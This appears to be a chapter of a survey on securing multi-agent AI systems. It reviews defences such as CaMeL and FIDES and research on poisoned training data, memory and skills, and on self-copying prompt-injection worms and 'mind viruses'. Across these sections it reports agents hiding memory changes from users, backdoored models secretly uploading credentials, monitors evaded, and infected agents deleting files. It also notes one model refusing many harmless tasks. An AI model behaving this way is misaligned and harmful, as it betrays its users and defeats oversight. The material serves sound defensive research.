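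All this depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a gap in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's private balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the flag keeps its public label even though it now reveals that the balance is high. Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter and inherits the gap. The gap is more serious for secrets than for instructions, where the danger is probably small because a flag like this can only select among texts that the trusted program already contains. Garby and colleagues built an alternative in which every operation carries labels forward, and proved its guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

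### What the protection stopped and what it cost

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks while exposed to text planted to divert it. Their version, MultiAgentDojo, divides the tools in each area among two to four agents under an orchestrator. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, which gave 949 attacked runs for each model and setting. "Individual" means CaMeL protected each agent separately.

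| Model | Attack success: none | Individual | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: none | Individual | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
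| Mean attack success | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | | | |

The 0.2% figure corresponds to about nine successes in 4,745 runs, all of them cases of boundary laundering. The rate is so low partly because the attack works only if the orchestrator puts the planted text into a request and the agent that receives the request has the tool the attacker wants. The benchmark pairs every task with every attack goal in the same area, and many of these pairs probably never meet both conditions. Some plans may also have failed before reaching the handover, since GPT-4.1 completed only 38% of ordinary tasks with individual protection.

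GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, so CaMeL could not improve its result. But the attack texts were not adapted to the target, and the planted database entry did deceive GPT-5.2 in the three-agent demonstration. An attacker who knows how a company's agents hand over work can target the weak point, so 0.2% is a poor estimate of that attacker's success rate. The case for multi-CaMeL rests mainly on its design, because zero successful attacks in 949 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4% for each model.

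Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the further drop in task completion from individual protection to multi-CaMeL as modest. That is fair for Claude Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed over a third fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL than with individual protection. Claude Fable 5's figures include many refusals of harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% with no protection and 84.4% with either individual protection or multi-CaMeL.

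The researchers also used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and counted the 112 that were possible to complete. Completion with no protection, individual protection and multi-CaMeL was:

| Model | None | Individual | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
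| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Stronger models generally lose less, with some exceptions. Most failures happened because a planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In some maintenance tasks, an agent could not find records for the requested machine or dates and returned nearby ones, and the parent's program continued unchanged. These tests ran without policies, so a real deployment could lose more. Garby and colleagues report that enabling CaMeL's policy checks halved its task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

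A system can also do poor work in a run that counts as complete. One task asks the system to read Dora's website and send her feedback on it. In a multi-CaMeL run that Peters-Gill and colleagues describe as completing the task, the orchestrator's program praised the site's clean design, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had written that praise before any agent fetched the page. Apart from the planted instruction, the page contained only an email address and a line identifying the site's owner.

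### False values inside a permitted plan

Dora's page also supplied the email address that the system used to invite her to Slack. An attacker able to edit the page could have substituted their own address and received the invitation. The plan already included an invitation, so the attack would not violate control-flow integrity. Only a policy on addresses could prevent it.

False information can also lead an agent to take the wrong branch of its plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its plans include routine steps such as closing a cookie notice, so an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can lead the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Policies are hard to apply here because the same click can open a preview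 or submit a payment.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with its own benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 configurations (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA and in 67 (90.5%) against an ordinary agent, so isolating the planner made almost no difference. The paper's defence, COBRA, limits which sites the agent may contact and which values it may send in each branch. These limits are set before the agent sees the screen, and software outside the model checks outgoing web requests and tool calls against them. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and retained 97% of task completion when there was no attack.

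These limits work only if the harm is visible in a request. On a separate benchmark, when COBRA had no detailed description of each site's operations, it let through all 14 attacks that misused a site the agent was allowed to visit. COBRA also cannot tell whether the condition for a branch is true. In the reminder program, a false payment date in the notes causes the agent to skip an email, and skipping is always permitted. When an action's authorisation depends on something only untrusted data can establish, COBRA's planner can ask the user, which puts a person back in the process.

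### Tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text

A planner that cannot look at the data has to prepare for everything the data might contain. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL-NOVA's plans for computer tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Even with these longer plans, CaMeL-NOVA kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work.

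Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, is more flexible. Its planner chooses one step at a time and can see trusted results as they arrive. Every piece of data has one label for trustworthiness and another for who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources, so a text based on one document open to Ann and Bob and another open to Bob and Carol is open only to Bob. When a tool returns data that would make the planner's context less trusted, FIDES hides that data in a variable. The planner can ask an isolated model about it and get an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A policy may then allow the planner to act on a yes-or-no answer, which cannot contain an instruction but can still be false, as in the reminder program.

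In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, an older model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks and none against FIDES with them. The checks alone also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but it then completed only 20.0% of Slack tasks, down from 93.3%. FIDES with checks completed 47.6%. On travel tasks, where the policies permitted more, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the ordinary agent with checks (41.0% against 73.0%). The researchers left the restricted-answers feature out of these tests.

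Costa and colleagues classed 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the right sequence of actions depends on what the tools return. For some of these tasks, the agent needs only a yes or no answer from the tool output. Others ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, so the untrusted text is itself the instruction. FIDES blocks most such banking tasks by design. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a verified signature on a document could justify looser restrictions, which would help with a supplier's official instructions but not with an email from a stranger.

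An agent can also read untrusted text freely if it first gives up its dangerous tools. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used computer-checked proofs to show that injections add no leaks if the tools they could call are permanently revoked when the agent first reads untrusted text. The proofs assume that each injection causes a single call and that the model's obedience follows a schedule fixed in advance. If the tools are revoked later, an injection can trigger calls to them before then. The proofs do not cover multi-agent systems, where revoking the reading agent's tools would not help if its report then reached another agent that still had them.

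### Systems that are not hierarchies

Multi-CaMeL relies on requests going down a tree and results coming back up. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to agents with several parents if an agent starts afresh for each parent or keeps untrusted results out of its later context. It is harder to extend to agents that message each other as equals, work in loops or share storage, because there may be no single trusted user and no clear point to separate instructions from data. The office system already has this problem, because a planner could load a note based on a customer's text from the shared memory store and treat it as trusted context.

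*SafeFlow*, by Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), handles more general patterns by passing risk labels along with every message, delegation and tool call. It holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path that led to them. Across four benchmarks, it reduced average attack success from 69.3% to 12.7%. The rate rose to 32.3% when the researchers added the most effective of four jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to ignore its safety training). These tests include harmful requests from users, so the rates are not comparable with multi-CaMeL's. SafeFlow also gives weaker assurance than multi-CaMeL, because a language model assigns some of the labels and reconstructs part of the context, and fixed rules can do little about a label the model missed.

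*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which traces data as agents store it in shared memory and later retrieve it. On its own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint detected 93.5% of the cases in which data from a source had affected a later action, and 92.1% of its detections were correct. It works offline on records of what the agents did, so it can help an investigator find the source of a bad action but cannot stop the action.

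## Poisoned training data, memory and add-ons

An instruction hidden in a web page can affect an agent only while the page is in the model's context, unless the system saves the instruction. A saved instruction can keep working long after the page is gone. It can be stored in four places: the model's training data, the document collections that agents search, the memory that agents write for themselves, and the add-ons that people install. Add-ons include tool descriptions and skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, for a particular kind of task.

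Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, compares stores of this kind by how content gets in, how long it stays and what an operator must reset to remove it. A similar comparison of the four stores gives:

| Store | Who can write to it | When the content takes effect | How long it lasts | Which agents it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text a web crawler collects, and whoever trains or fine-tunes the model | After training, often only when a trigger appears | Until the operator replaces the model | All that run on the model or a version derived from it |
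| Document collection | Anyone who can edit a document in it | When a search returns the passage | Until someone removes the document and its index entry | All that search the collection |
| Persistent memory | The agents, and through them anyone whose text they read | When an agent loads the entry, often in a later session | Until the entry expires or someone deletes it | One agent, or all that share the memory |
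| Skills and tool descriptions | The publisher, and anyone who takes over its account | When the harness loads them | Until someone uninstalls them, or longer if they changed something else | All that install them |

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The model otherwise works normally, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models safer, because 0.1% of their training data is more text than most attackers could insert.

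Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more data. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. An attack counted as successful if the model produced gibberish after the trigger. Attacks with 250 documents succeeded at every model size, but those with 100 failed. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text, which was only 0.00016% for the largest model with 250 documents.

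Making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but it does not give an attacker control of the model. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They found the same pattern when they trained a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test agents, or whether a backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

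In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The poisoned documents read like ordinary technical notes and stated as fact that a certain trigger calls for a certain command, which downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. When poison made up 0.1% of the data and the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the largest model produced the command for 92.7% of test requests. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

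The 92.7% figure counts a request as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 runs, so the rate for a single run could be as low as 8%. The attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents and a rare character string as the trigger, the command appeared for 1.4% of requests, again counting any of 32 runs. Planting a dangerous action in an agent therefore seems to take many more poisoned documents than planting gibberish. But success with the company-name trigger rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, and leading models are far larger than the ones tested.

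An outsider also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a large web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to select training data:

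```
0.034 x 0.719 x 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%
```

An attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. At the same rate, planting the half-million documents used in the main test by Hu and colleagues would take nearly 400 million pages. Even the estimate of 190,000 is optimistic for the attacker, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens.

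Graf and colleagues also planted preferences between competing companies in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Clean instruction training removed most of the effect, and it removed more in larger models, the opposite of the trend Hu and colleagues found. Neither study tested why, but the reason may be that a brand preference affects ordinary answers, so ordinary training can correct it, while the clean data doesn't cover triggered commands.

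An attacker who publishes a model doesn't have to get past anyone's filters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open-weight models to behave normally until the system date reached 2026, and then to upload the user's credentials while doing the requested work. The models did this for at least 99.6% of requests, and in the main test their replies didn't mention it. Across 161 training runs, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data. This supports Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the threshold here was higher and the experiments covered only fine-tuning.

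The main way to prevent poisoning of training data is to use signed sources with recorded provenance, so that a developer can prefer known suppliers and trace everything that came from a bad one. A signature proves who supplied the data or model, but a malicious publisher can sign its own backdoored model, so operators also need to check what agents do. The monitor built by Pallakonda and colleagues examines each tool call before it runs. It caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, but the malicious calls were all the same upload, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other attacks. If an operator finds a backdoor, rollback means returning to a model from before the poisoning or training a new one.

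### Why agents on the same model can fail together

All agents that run on a backdoored model have the backdoor, including any agent that checks the others. Suppose a trigger appears in one task in 1,000, and each of two agents misbehaves 99.6% of the time when it sees the trigger. Each agent then misbehaves in about one task in 1,000. If both see the same trigger, they also misbehave together in about one task in 1,000, compared with about one in a million if their failures were independent. The second agent therefore adds almost no protection.

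Giving the agents different training does not necessarily help, because backdoors survived clean post-training in tests by Hu and colleagues. A programming agent and a reviewer derived from the same base model could therefore both retain a backdoor. Using a stronger model may not help either, since *BackdoorAgent* (2026) found that more capable models were not consistently more resistant. Using models from different developers is better, but developers often collect text from the same web crawls, so one set of poisoned pages could reach several of them.

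There is less evidence on how often agents with a shared model fail together in practice. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. That study tested older kinds of machine-learning programs on hospital and network data, so the figure does not apply to language models.

### Document collections

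To search a collection by meaning, a system converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. An attacker therefore has to get a passage into the collection and make it resemble the questions agents will ask. *AgentPoison* (2024), by Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, combined these steps and became the starting point for much of the later work on memory attacks. Matsuoka describes the attack as creating a backdoor in an agent's memory or knowledge base without training the model.

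*AgentPoison* assumed that the attacker could place records in the store directly. MINJA, which followed in 2025, needed only ordinary queries, because the agent itself wrote the malicious records while answering them. The news site Forkast reports that MINJA succeeded over 80% of the time.

A poisoned passage can mislead an agent with a false statement, even if it contains no instruction, as tests by Zhan and colleagues showed. The passage affects an agent only when a search returns it, so it may do nothing for months and then mislead every agent that asks a certain question.

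Write permissions are the natural defence for a document collection. A company can separate documents that only authorised staff can edit from those that customers or the public can change, and let agents with dangerous tools search only the staff-edited documents. This won't help if an employee copies an outsider's text into a trusted document. The company can restore the clean text from version history, but must also rebuild the index and clear any saved copies. Nguyen and colleagues warn that one poisoned embedding in a shared cache can affect dozens of agents for hours, until the cache expires.

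### False memories from a single email

An attack on persistent memory succeeds only if an agent stores the false entry, loads it in a later session and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured these steps separately by adding attacks to documents such as news articles and legal filings. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change an agent's actions. When a separate program managed the memory, the full attack changed the assistant's conversation in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests, depending on the model.

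*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one email plants a memory in an agent. The memory stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive topic such as money or health, and the agent then sends the user's information to the attacker.

MemGhost, the memory attack disclosed in July 2026, also hides its change to the agent's memory from the user. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the malicious emails by testing them on a local imitation of a personal agent. They then tried each email once on the real agent, with no feedback. The main target was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and keeps its memory in text files. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply and later acted on it.

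The researchers ran 56 test cases in scheduled checks of the inbox, which the agent performs without being asked, and in checks that the user requested. They then repeated the requested checks with one added sentence asking the agent to report what it had checked and done:

| Agent | Success: scheduled | Success: requested | Success: with report | Memory stored despite report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
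| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% | 94.6% |

The report exposed most of the attacks, but it often didn't prevent them. The false memory remained in the store, so the user still had to notice the change and remove it. After a scheduled check, it's possible that no one will read such a report. Simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a test that used only these attacks would have made both agents look safe.

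Existing defences missed many of the attacks. A filter that examined each email missed 91.6% of them. A monitor that reviewed the full record of the agent's actions missed 93.5% on OpenClaw and 40.4% on the Claude Code SDK. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the emails making the memory change look like a normal part of the task.

OpenClaw's scheduled runs also created a less direct route into memory. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) found that material the agent read in the background entered the same session as the user's conversation, and the agent could later save it to long-term memory. The tests used a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. A fix proposed in February would remove some routine background exchanges, but background and foreground work would still share a session.

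Companies have already tried to influence AI assistants' memories outside the laboratory. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 examples of what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, from 31 companies. The finding does not show how many assistants stored the recommendations or acted on them.

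### Quarantine and expiry for memory

The obvious defence, having a model check each new memory and reject suspicious ones, can fail. *ZoneClaw* (2026) gives an example in which an email claimed that the company copied all outgoing mail to an outside address for audit purposes. The monitor found the compliance reason plausible and approved the memory, and the agent then treated the rule as established procedure.

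Quarantine works better if it depends on where an entry came from rather than how convincing it sounds. The system could save the audit rule as an unconfirmed claim from an email, and the agent could show the rule to the user but not follow it. An authorised person would have to confirm the rule before it could affect who receives mail, which would mean more approval requests.

Setting expiry dates on memory entries limits the damage from false ones that get past other checks. A temporary delivery address might last a week, after which the agent has to check it again with the original source. Summaries and copies must keep the original expiry date. Otherwise, an agent that rewrites its memory every few days will keep renewing the false entry before it expires.

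### How shared memory multiplies one bad write

An attacker needs to get a false entry into a shared memory only once, because other agents then load it during their ordinary work. If 20 agents each load the entry five times a day and nobody notices for two weeks, that one write leads to 1,400 reads, and an agent could act on the false entry after any of them.

Sharing memory also exposes careful agents to the mistakes of careless ones. An agent that would refuse to save a false memory from an email may still trust it once another agent has saved it, because the entry looks like internal knowledge. The memory's safety for all the agents therefore depends largely on the one that is easiest to trick into saving false entries. In the office system, the orchestrator writes the notes on each job, and all three agents read them.

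Giving each agent a separate memory would contain the damage, but the agents would lose the benefits of sharing one. A compromise is to let agents write freely to their own memories but require review before an entry is added to the shared one. Agents that read outside material then could not directly change what the others remember. An agent could still pass the false claim on in a message, and the next section covers messages that make agents copy them.

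### Skills and tool descriptions

A malicious add-on can do harm without anyone calling it. The model reads every server's tool descriptions, so one server's description could contain instructions to misuse another server's tool. A skill that includes code is even more dangerous, because the code can do harm without influencing the model.

Attackers have used this route against OpenClaw, whose users install skills from the ClawHub marketplace. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* that attackers uploaded skills containing hidden instructions or ordinary malware, which turned users' devices into botnets, networks of computers under an attacker's control. When they reported this in March 2026, ClawHub did not rigorously audit skills or verify their signatures before publishing them. OpenClaw also ran directly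 on the user's computer and had the same access to files as the user, so a malicious skill did not have to break out of a restricted environment. The report doesn't give the number of malicious skills or of people who installed them.

Ying and colleagues propose checking a skill's code for unsafe operations and its description for text that would steer the model. Signatures reveal when someone other than the publisher has altered a skill. An operator can guard against a later malicious update by approving one exact version and having the harness refuse any other until someone reviews it. The operator can do the same for tool descriptions, which a remote server could otherwise change after the user has approved them.

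Uninstalling a malicious skill does not undo everything it may have done. Matsuoka recommends also rebuilding the software environment and replacing every credential the skill could reach. If the skill could write to memory, the operator has to check the memory too, because entries the skill wrote would remain even after the skill was uninstalled or the model replaced.

### Why rollback must include later conclusions

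Agents reuse what they remember, so a false entry can produce others that look unrelated. The office system could go wrong in three steps:

1. In January, a customer writes in its delivery notes that the sales manager agreed to let it pay within 60 days. The orchestrator stores this as a fact about the customer.
2. In February, the orchestrator summarises its memory to save space. The customer is a building firm, so the summary includes a rule that building firms usually have 60 days to pay.
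3. In March, the orchestrator applies the rule to twelve other building firms and stores a later reminder date for each.

In April, an employee finds the false payment terms and deletes the January entry. The rule and the twelve reminder dates remain, and none of them mentions the original customer or contains the attacker's words. The orchestrator could recreate the deleted entry by applying the rule to that customer.

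To repair the memory, the employee needs a record of which entries and outside texts the orchestrator had read when it wrote each new entry. The employee has to remove the false delivery note first, or the orchestrator may read it on the next run and repeat the error. The employee can then remove the January entry and every entry derived from it, and have the orchestrator recalculate the reminder dates from the signed contracts. These repairs don't reverse actions outside the memory. The company can send the late reminders, but it could not recall a statement that an agent had emailed to the wrong address.

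Restoring a clean copy of the whole memory from before January is simpler and does not depend on complete records, but it discards three months of legitimate entries. It also works only if the company knows when the poisoning began and has kept a copy that old. Both conditions are harder to meet when poisoned entries lie dormant before taking effect.

Tracing what came from the false entry can be just as burdensome. If an agent loads its entire memory in every run, every entry written after the false one is suspect, because the agent had already read the false entry when it wrote them. If the agent loads only a few relevant entries, fewer later entries are suspect. A tracing system such as NeuroTaint could reduce the number further, but it misses some cases.

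*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes rollback as much harder with several agents than with one. An agent may have copied the payment rule into its private notes or a document that other agents search, and restoring the shared memory would not remove those copies. Safe recovery therefore requires pausing the agents that read the false entry, cleaning every store they could have written to, and restarting them without their old working text. Otherwise, one agent that still has the rule can write it back into the clean memory.

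## Messages that copy themselves from agent to agent

A false entry in shared memory affects only the agents that load that memory. A message that tells agents to pass it on can travel further, because every agent that obeys sends it to others. Researchers call such a message a worm, after the programs that copy themselves between computers. They call an agent infected once it has the message and will pass it on. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* uses the term differently, for small AI models that could copy themselves onto televisions and appliances.

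### What a self-copying message needs

To spread, the message needs an agent that acts on it, storage until that agent can send something, and an outgoing channel to another agent. The office system could provide all three. Suppose some customers have their own assistants, which read incoming email and can edit the customers' delivery notes. One customer's notes contain an instruction to copy them into every message and record. The database agent includes the notes in its report, the orchestrator adds them to the reminders, and the notification agent emails them to everyone on the list. Any customer's assistant that obeys will save the instruction in that customer's delivery notes, where the database agent will find it next month. If the notification agent could only fill in amounts on a fixed template, its emails could not carry the instruction.

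A message can spread without long-term storage, because an agent's working text can hold it until the agent next sends something. OpenAI found such cases in June 2026 while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). In one simulated task, an instruction in an email led an agent to quote the whole email in its reply, which passed the instruction to the recipient. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports similar results with files and Slack messages. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulations, and its examples show one agent reproducing the message rather than a chain of agents passing it on.

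### The first demonstrations

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues introduced Morris II, which spread through poisoned emails between assistants that searched stored mail when writing replies. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that Morris II never controlled the assistants themselves and stopped spreading once searches no longer returned the poisoned email.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested teams of agents within one application, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. One agent read an outside document and passed its work down a line of others, such as a summariser and an editor. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an ordinary injection often failed to get past the second agent, but a self-copying one could go further.

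They also simulated a town in which GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. The message reached all 10 agents in 4.7 turns and all 20 in 6.3. That is close to the fastest possible spread. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number infected can at most double each turn, so reaching 20 agents takes at least five turns. But the message spread this well only when its wording made the agents' memory system rate it as important. Without that wording, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

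### AgentWorm

In a study released in March 2026 and later revised, Zhang and colleagues tested an attack on OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active instances. An infected agent persuades another agent in a shared chat to save a malicious message in a file of operating rules that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. When the newly infected agent restarts, it carries out a harmful action and passes the message on in its own chats. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the message, carried out the action and passed the message on.

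The researchers ran unmodified OpenClaw on a private network and infected the first agent themselves. The message reached the next agent through a link to a web page, a recommended skill or the text of the chat. They tested each route with three harmful actions: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from the attacker's server. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials in total.

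| Model | Web link | Skill | Chat text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most successful route for every model except Minimax-M2.5, and attackers have already uploaded malicious skills to OpenClaw's marketplace. However, the researchers installed some skill packages in advance, so the 82% may not fully reflect how hard it is to get an agent to install a stranger's skill. Repeated attempts also helped. An infected agent could make up to three attempts of eight turns each, and the average success rate on the first attempt alone was 46%.

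Blocking the harmful action did not always stop the message from spreading. Kimi-K2.5 carried out the action in 48% of trials but passed the message on in 55%, so some of its agents spread the message without carrying out the action. An operator who monitored only for harmful commands would miss these agents.

An adapted version of the attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5. Hermes scans skills for dangerous commands before installing them. Its scanner blocked all the original versions and none of the adapted ones.

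### Why copies degrade

Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops, where a hop is one agent infecting the next. The average chain lasted 4.8 hops when the message spread through skills, 4.1 through web links and 3.0 through chat text. An agent that recommends a skill or shares a link passes on only a pointer, and the next agent fetches an identical file. With chat text, the agent has to write the message out again, and the wording changes. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions for saving the message became vaguer.

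Each hop succeeded 74% of the time with chat text and 96% with skills. If those rates stayed the same at every hop, about 22% of chat messages would make it through five hops, compared with 82% of skills. The tests appear to have used Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and the easiest to persuade, so chains through a mixture of models would probably be shorter.

Attackers can design messages to survive rewriting. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) had one model write messages, another summarise and paraphrase them, and a third check whether the instructions to save and spread them remained. The optimised messages kept more of those instructions than ordinary ones. Their attack also travelled three hops between agents on different frameworks. These results show that rewriting by agents is not a dependable defence. Zha and Wang withhold their detailed measurements until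 the frameworks' developers have had time to respond, so the paper does not show how much attackers gain by optimising their messages.

### Mind viruses

In August 2026, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Swiss university EPFL released *Mind Viruses*, a study of messages that spread mainly by persuasion. The paper uses the term "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to pass it on.

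The researchers produced the messages by a form of artificial selection. In the main version, the language model Kimi K2.5 wrote nine candidates, and the researchers measured how well each one spread. Kimi K2.5 then read records of the conversations and revised the best three, and the cycle usually ran for up to 14 generations. The researchers chose Kimi K2.5 because Claude models refused to write the messages.

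In one experiment, researchers infected one agent in a team of six coding agents and allowed it only to send messages. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, generally spread on all the models tested. A call for AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the infected agent could reach only one teammate, the message rarely spread beyond that teammate.

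The other experiment used pairs of agents modelled on OpenClaw. Each pair could talk for ten turns, after which the agents kept only their files and the infected ones met new partners. Four messages that called for specific actions spread at fairly steady rates from hop to hop. The mildest had agents write an advertisement for a cryptocurrency. The most destructive had them delete files. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) describes one run in which agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied a home directory containing credentials and a software project.

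The infection rate depended heavily on where an agent saved the message. OpenClaw-style agents have an editable file, `SOUL.md`, that becomes part of their system prompt. Agents that saved the message there infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it in an ordinary file. The rate was lower for ordinary files mostly because those agents did not try to pass the message on after waking up.

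Messages promoting ideologies tended to change as agents passed them on. One about American dominance became a note about agents' dependence on Linux and kept spreading with little of its original meaning left. The selection process eventually favoured messages containing instructions to copy them word for word.

More capable models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the message from its own file and warned its partner.

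### The reproduction number

Whether a message spreads widely depends on its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new infections caused by one infected agent when most others are still uninfected. A simple version is:

```
R = c x p x d
```

Here *c* is the number of new agents that an infected agent contacts in each cycle of activity, *p* is the chance of infecting each one, and *d* is the number of cycles the agent stays infected. If *R* is above 1, each generation of infections tends to be larger than the last. If *R* is below 1, the message dies out.

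Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts and use the 84% success rate for Minimax-M2.5, which gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per cycle. At that rate, one infected agent leads to about four infections in the first generation, 18 in the second and 74 in the third. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold as a number of contacts, which must exceed 1/*p*. Two contacts are enough at the 55% rate for agents that saved the message in `SOUL.md`, while the 17% rate for ordinary files requires six.

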